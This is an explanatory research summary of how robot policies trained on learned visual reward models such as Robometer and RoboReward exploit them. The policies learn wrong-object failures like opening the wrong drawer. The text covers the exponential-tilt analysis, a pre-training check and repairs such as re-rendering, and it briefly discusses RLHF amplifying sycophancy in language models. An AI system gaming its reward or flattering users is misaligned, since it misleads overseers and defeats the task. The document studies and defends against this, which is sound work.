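An instruction is easier to provide than a set of photographs, but the reward can then change with the instruction's wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same video gets a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

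They collected 21,673 paraphrases for 2,390 recordings, about nine each. Some paraphrases replace words with synonyms, some change the sentence structure, and some describe the desired result instead of the action. Three language models checked each paraphrase, and it was rejected if any of them found a change in meaning. In a sample of 210 paraphrases, this check caught 24 of the 25 that people considered different in meaning.

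The table shows how often a recording received contradictory scores, meaning a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another.

| Model | Synonyms | Sentence structure | Action or result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward 4B | 3% | 7% | 9% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3% | 10% | 11% |

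RoboReward was the most stable, and larger general-purpose models weren't reliably better than smaller ones. But Jeung and colleagues took their recordings from RoboReward's test set, so RoboReward's advantage may be smaller on other recordings. They did not include Robometer in this comparison, and newer general-purpose models may do better.

In these rates, a recording counts as contradictory if any two paraphrases of its instruction lead to different verdicts. A single paraphrase reversed RoboReward 4B's original verdict in only 1% to 4.5% of cases. In reinforcement learning, though, the instruction usually stays the same throughout training, so an error caused by its wording is systematic. Averaging the scores over several paraphrases should help, but, as with an ensemble, it doesn't remove errors that all the wordings share.

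### Filtering recordings and rewarding every step

These error rates are good enough for filtering finished attempts, because the model only has to rank better recordings above worse ones, and it doesn't matter if it missed a setback along the way. If 30% of a collection were full successes and the selected tenth had double that share, the selection would be a better training set than the whole collection, but 40% of it would still not be full successes.

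The Robometer experiments support this use. Robometer's developers used it to select 100 clips per task from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot, then fine-tuned a policy on them. On two tasks, the resulting policies succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as policies trained on clips chosen by the best alternative method. A false positive here adds one bad clip, and the recordings don't change in response to the scores. Errors could do more harm if a team repeatedly filtered its newest policy's attempts and trained on them.

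Rewarding every step is much riskier. Suppose a robot earns the change in its progress score, and that lifting a cup adds 0.2. Dropping it should subtract 0.2, but the model detects only 26% of drops. Each lift and drop then earns the robot about 0.15 on average, and after seven rounds the score is close to its maximum with the cup still on the table. A real model takes the earlier frames into account, so later lifts might add less. A reward based on changes in progress closes the loophole in the vacuum-cleaner example only if the score falls when the robot undoes its work. False alarms would also often penalise the right action, because the median specialised model predicted a setback in a quarter of the intervals in which the robot was making progress.

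Robometer's results on the real arm show that training on such a reward can still work, but those runs lasted only 10,000 steps, started from a capable policy, and used a method that keeps the robot close to what it already does. A longer run or a less constrained policy would have more opportunity to find setbacks that the reward misses. In the CriticHack experiments, which Liang and colleagues cite, optimising against a frozen learned reward could raise task success and wrong-object failures at the same time.

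Grading each attempt only at the end, as Lee and colleagues did in their robot experiments, is safer because the policy receives no reward for temporary progress. However, the policy gets less guidance during the attempt, and it can still receive the top grade with the wrong object or when the view is blocked.

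## CriticHack: optimising robot policies against learned visual rewards

A reward model that gives high scores for handling the wrong object could teach a policy to do so. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with the reward models Robometer and RoboReward-8B and recorded which objects the robots handled. (This is a different group from the Luo and Xu who developed HIL-SERL.) Training made the robots better at the task, but it also made them more likely to act on the wrong object in one of the two tasks and in one version of the other.

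Luo and colleagues call this a *wrong-object failure*. The robot carries out the instructed action on another object, and the requested task fails.

### Opening the middle drawer

In the main task, a simulated arm receives the instruction "open the middle drawer" when the upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It is a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer ends less open than that and the upper drawer has moved out by more than 20 mm. In most of the other failures, the robot achieves little. The simulator's record of the drawers determines the outcome, and it serves as a true reward because the reward models never receive it.

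The policies are *diffusion policies*, which generate a short series of arm movements by starting from random noise and removing it in several steps. The initial policy was trained only on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then adjusted all 252 million parameters of the network that removes the noise, over 40 rounds of 126 attempts. At the end of each attempt, a frozen copy of Robometer received eight camera frames and the instruction. The policy's reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame. With RoboReward-8B, the reward was the model's expected grade, rescaled from 0 to 1.

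As a control, Luo and colleagues trained the same starting policy in the same way on the simulator's measure of completion. This measure is how far the middle drawer is open at the end, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1.

Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
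| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Control: simulator's measure of completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Luo and colleagues later added three more runs each for Robometer and the control. Across all sixteen runs, wrong-object failures increased by at least 7.4 points with Robometer and at most 4.1 points with the control. Since only the reward differed, this is strong evidence that Robometer caused the increase on this cabinet. But the experiments cover only two tasks, and no other group appears to have published a replication or a reply yet.

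The recipe in the third row comes from *Robometer*. The robot loses 1 point per step, gains points for predicted progress, and stops once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures crossed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes. The failures that crossed it did so earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes, so opening the wrong drawer was often the quicker way to stop losing points.

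Luo and colleagues repeated the Robometer experiment with a second starting policy and drawer layout. This policy had already trained on both reward models, which may confound the results. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures rose by 3.8 points, whereas they fell by 1.6 points in a control.

They then compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Over five runs, 302 of the other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. So training had mostly replaced attempts that achieved little with attempts that opened a drawer, sometimes the wrong one, rather than turning successes into wrong-object failures.

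### The same policies on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues also ran the policies on a physical arm in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. For each reward, they ran 40 trials for each of three training runs, and they randomised the order of the conditions within each round.

| Policy | Trials | Success | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 120 | 10.8% | 8.3% |
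| Trained on Robometer | 120 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measure | 120 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups differ by 14.2 points (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0), so an effect is likely but its size is uncertain. The increase in success from 10.8% to 17.5% could be due to chance.

All the training took place in simulation. The physical trials show that the behaviour carried over to a real cabinet, but not whether training on real camera images would produce it. Robometer does seem to make the same mistake with real images, though. On videos of the 120 trials before training, it gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.01 for other failures.

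### Why both usual checks passed

Before training on a reward model, a developer would normally check that it separates successes from failures. Robometer did this well on the starting policy's attempts, with an AUROC (the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure) of 0.850. But when the only failures included were wrong-object failures, its AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

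The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, and the AUROC between successes and the other failures was 0.914. So

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.85.$$

The overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, because the many other failures are easy to tell apart from successes. The overall figure can therefore hide poor performance on wrong-object failures, the only kind that matters.

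The other usual check, whether the policy succeeds more often after training, would have missed the problem because success did rise. Plotting the learned reward against the true reward during training wouldn't have exposed it either, because both went up. The control suggests that a better reward would have raised success slightly more, but a developer without a control run couldn't make that comparison. Only a separate count of wrong-object failures shows the problem.

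To diagnose Robometer's error, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored about 0.01. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for those that had opened the top one. So Robometer's score depended on the type of task but hardly on which drawer was in the instruction. RoboReward-8B made the same error, so an ensemble of the two would have made it too.

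This seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' benchmark, where Robometer rarely scored a failure with the wrong object or destination as highly as a typical success. The drawers may be a harder case because they look alike, and only the word "middle" identifies the right one. Robometer's training data could also explain the mistake. It included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but *Robometer* describes drawing these pairs from across the whole dataset. In most of them, the video probably shows a different scene from the one in the instruction, so the model could reject the pair without checking which of several similar objects the robot had moved. Luo and colleagues recommend adding failures in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

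### The exponential tilt

Robometer scored wrong-object failures slightly lower than successes on the starting policy's attempts, yet training made both more common. A short calculation explains why.

Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the starting policy produces the attempt $\tau$, and $r(\tau)$ the learned reward for that attempt. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ (called $\lambda$ earlier), we look for the distribution $q$ that maximises

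$$\sum_\tau q(\tau)\, r(\tau) - \beta \sum_\tau q(\tau) \log \frac{q(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}.$$

Define $f(\tau) = \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$ and let $Z$ be the sum of $f$ over all attempts. Then $r = \beta \log (f/\pi_0)$. If we substitute this into the objective, $\pi_0$ cancels and leaves

$$-\beta \sum_\tau q(\tau) \log \frac{q(\tau)}{f(\tau)} = -\beta\, \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, f/Z\big) + \beta \log Z.$$

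Only the KL term depends on $q$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

This is the earlier formula for the best regularised policy, called the *exponential tilt* of the starting policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the same short proof. The formula is much older than its use with learned rewards. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that research on language models largely rediscovered it.

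Now group the attempts by outcome. If an outcome $c$ has the share $p_0(c)$ before training, its share under the best policy is

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\, \frac{E\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\big]}{E\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]},$$

where both averages are over the starting policy's attempts. When the penalty is heavy, $r/\beta$ is small and $e^{r/\beta} \approx 1 + r/\beta$. This gives

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right),$$

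with $\bar r_c$ for the outcome's mean reward and $\bar r$ for the mean over all attempts. So an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean. A failure doesn't have to score higher than success to grow. It only has to score higher than the attempts it replaces.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same rule for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, such agreement becomes more common if answers that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user.

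The drawer task gives a worked example, simplified by assigning the same reward to every attempt with the same outcome. $1/\beta = 2$ is only for illustration. The first two rewards are Robometer's averages, and the 0.18 for other failures follows from the overall mean of 0.32.

| Outcome | Share before | Reward $r$ | Factor $e^{2r}$ | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
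| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

We get the last column by multiplying each starting share by its factor and dividing by the sum of the three products, 2.08. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow, while the share of other failures shrinks. The trained policies ended at about 27% and 25%.

Luo and colleagues did a fuller calculation with the individual scores of all 512 attempts. They chose $\beta$ so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. The calculation predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Over eight training runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

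The formula was less accurate for some other rewards. For one that scored wrong-object failures very low, it predicted a 33-point gain in success, but the policies gained 16. The formula also describes an idealised training method, whereas the actual runs limited the size of each update and had no penalty for distance from the starting policy. The tilt only changes how common existing attempts are, but training can also produce movements the starting policy never made.

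### When success itself falls

Much stronger optimisation would eventually favour success in the worked example, because successes score slightly higher than wrong-object failures. But the share of wrong-object failures would first rise to about 37%, and it would fall below its starting value only when $1/\beta$ passed about 54.

The result is different for the second starting policy, where Robometer's average reward was 0.70 for wrong-object failures, 0.63 for successes and 0.34 overall. If we again use one reward per outcome, the other failures score about 0.13 and the shares change as follows.

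| $1/\beta$ | Success | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (before training) | 23% | 17% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 6 | 45% | 49% |
| 20 | 25% | 75% |
| 50 | 4% | 96% |

At first, successes and wrong-object failures both replace the low-scoring failures. Once those are nearly gone, wrong-object failures can become more common only by replacing successes, so the success rate rises and then falls. A developer who stopped at $1/\beta = 2$ would see only the rise. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in language models.

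The policies that started from this point moved only a short way, so they stayed in the first phase. Luo and colleagues observed the second phase in other experiments, which kept the policy's network fixed and trained only the choice of which of 24 fixed noise sequences to give it. In one run on the drawer task with Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 trials, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. In a second run, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53.

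This method resembles DSRL, which the RoboReward and Robometer experiments used. Keeping a robot close to movements it has already learned should prevent some kinds of exploitation, such as strange arm poses. It doesn't help here, because opening the wrong drawer is one of those learned movements.

The formula gives a prediction for 26 settings in these restricted experiments, where a setting is one drawer run, or one stacking run tested with one colour of decoy. Across these settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. The drawer task comes closest to a real test of the formula, where the best choice among 24 sequences follows the tilt exactly, apart from errors in estimating each sequence's average reward. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 training runs. There was no such increase in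 any of the six drawer runs with LIV, an older model that measures how well an image matches a sentence.

### Predictions made before training

The main drawer result came before the explanation, so it isn't an independent test of that explanation. For a second task, Luo and colleagues fixed their predictions in advance.

The robot has to put a bright red cube, the target, on a wooden block. Another cube, the decoy, stands nearby and is either blue or almost the same red. The starting policy learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the target and half the decoy. It chooses a cube mostly by position, so if the two cubes swap places, it usually stacks the other one.

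On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt. On the stacking task, a policy that chooses one position more often stacks whichever cube is there more often and the other cube less often. A decoy stack therefore replaces a target stack, so the rule has to compare the scores of those two.

When the decoy was nearly red, Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second position, whichever cube stood there. Training was therefore predicted to increase decoy stacks if the decoy stood in the second position, but not if the target did.

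| Placement | Mean score, target stacks | Mean score, decoy stacks | Predicted increase in decoy stacks? | Decoy stacks before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.55 | 0.67 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.73 | 0.52 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | 0.67 | 0.45 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct, with three Robometer runs for each placement. In the first placement, a control trained on true success removed the decoy stacks completely. In the other two placements, the Robometer runs also removed them completely, and success rose to 88% and 84%.

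The first two rows are the most convincing evidence. They use the same reward model, cubes and training method, and only the positions differ. In one case the policy learned to stack the wrong cube, and in the other it learned the task. A single measure of Robometer's accuracy couldn't predict both results.

In the third placement, the policy was trained with both decoys. Robometer scored the decoy's position above the target's when the decoy was nearly red, but it gave the blue decoy very low scores. Since the policy makes roughly the same choice of position for both decoys, the scores should be averaged across the two, and the target's average is higher. If Luo and colleagues had applied the rule to each decoy separately, they would have predicted a fall in the target's share of stacks with the near-red decoy, but the share rose with both.

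### A check before training

The rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, so it can serve as a test of a reward model before any reinforcement learning:

1. Run the starting policy on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

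This took 120 to 512 attempts, whereas one training run took 5,040. The simulator provides the labels in simulation, and a person can label a physical robot's attempts by watching the videos.

Luo and colleagues report nine studies and made predictions for seven of them before training began. In the five studies that the check flagged, the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than the true reward, and in the other four it did not. This is a good record, but the studies overlap, since five use the drawer task, four the stacking task, and several share a starting policy.

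The last step also requires judging which attempts compete. In the second stacking placement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52, below the target stacks but well above the overall mean of 0.34. Comparing them with all attempts would have produced a false alarm, which Luo and colleagues avoided because they had found out how the policy chooses a cube. Someone with a new task would have to do the same.

The check can only find kinds of failure that someone has thought to label. For a robot arm in front of three drawers, opening the wrong drawer is an obvious failure to label, but blocking the camera might not be. The starting policy also has to produce a given kind of failure often enough for it to be noticed. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 512 attempts.

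Another weakness is that the rule compares means, while strong optimisation depends on the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the change as optimisation gets stronger. If 95% of wrong-object failures in the worked example scored 0.1 and the other 5% scored 1.0, their mean would be 0.145, below the overall mean, so the check would not flag them. Their share would fall from 14% to 12% at $1/\beta = 2$, but would be 59% at $1/\beta = 10$. A developer should therefore also check which attempts score highest. Among all the attempts by the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures.

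### Changing the reward

If the check raises an alarm, training more gently doesn't solve the problem. In the runs from the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had increased by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Stopping early would have limited this increase but lost most of the gain in success.

Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" doesn't help either. The top-drawer instruction raises the scores of attempts that opened the middle drawer, so the difference usually ranks successes below wrong-object failures.

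For this task, a small success classifier whose training data included the right failures was a much better reward than a general model that had learned from a million recordings. Luo and colleagues fitted a logistic classifier to 384 attempts labelled by the simulator. Three quarters of these came from policies in earlier training runs, including some trained on learned rewards, so the data probably contained many of the failures that such training encourages. Policies trained on the frozen classifier gained 15.8 points of success, with no increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's made almost no difference. However, the classifier needed labelled attempts, which a general reward model is supposed to make unnecessary.

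The other repair keeps Robometer and needs no labels. In a wrong-object failure, the score comes from moving an object that the instruction doesn't name, so Luo and colleagues remove that movement from the images. After each attempt, they restore the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, put every unnamed object back where it started, and render the frames again. The robot and the middle drawer stay as they were in each frame. Robometer then scores the new frames with the same instruction.

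If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show the cabinet as it was at the start, with an arm in front of it. On the starting policy's attempts, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. In the stacking placement that had gone wrong, the average for decoy stacks fell from 0.67 to 0.01. The check therefore predicted no increase in either task.

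Training confirmed this. On the drawer task, three runs with the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on the simulator's own measure. In the stacking placement, success rose from 19% to 82%, and none of the final policies stacked the decoy in any of its 128 test attempts. On the physical arm, the drawer policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on the original scores. (These trials took place after the others instead of alternating with them, so changes in the set-up could have had some influence.)

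Two further experiments tested whether it was necessary to put the objects back. When Luo and colleagues rendered the frames again but left the objects where the robot had put them, the wrong-object failures returned in both tasks. They also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, this rule rejected 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes because the robot had also nudged another drawer. Successes fell from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts.

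With re-rendering, the reward no longer depends on what happens to objects the instruction doesn't name, so a policy isn't penalised for knocking them over on the way to the right one. The method also requires knowing which objects the instruction names, which is easy for three drawers but harder for "tidy the table".

The main limit of re-rendering is that it needs a simulator. A simulator that can put the upper drawer back can also measure how far the middle one is open, and training on that measurement worked just as well. Re-rendering is more useful for tasks such as draping a cloth, where the simulator records the position of everything but nobody has a good formula for success. Luo and colleagues did not test such a task. A policy that trains on a physical robot has no stored state to restore, so the wrong drawer stays open in the video that the reward model scores.
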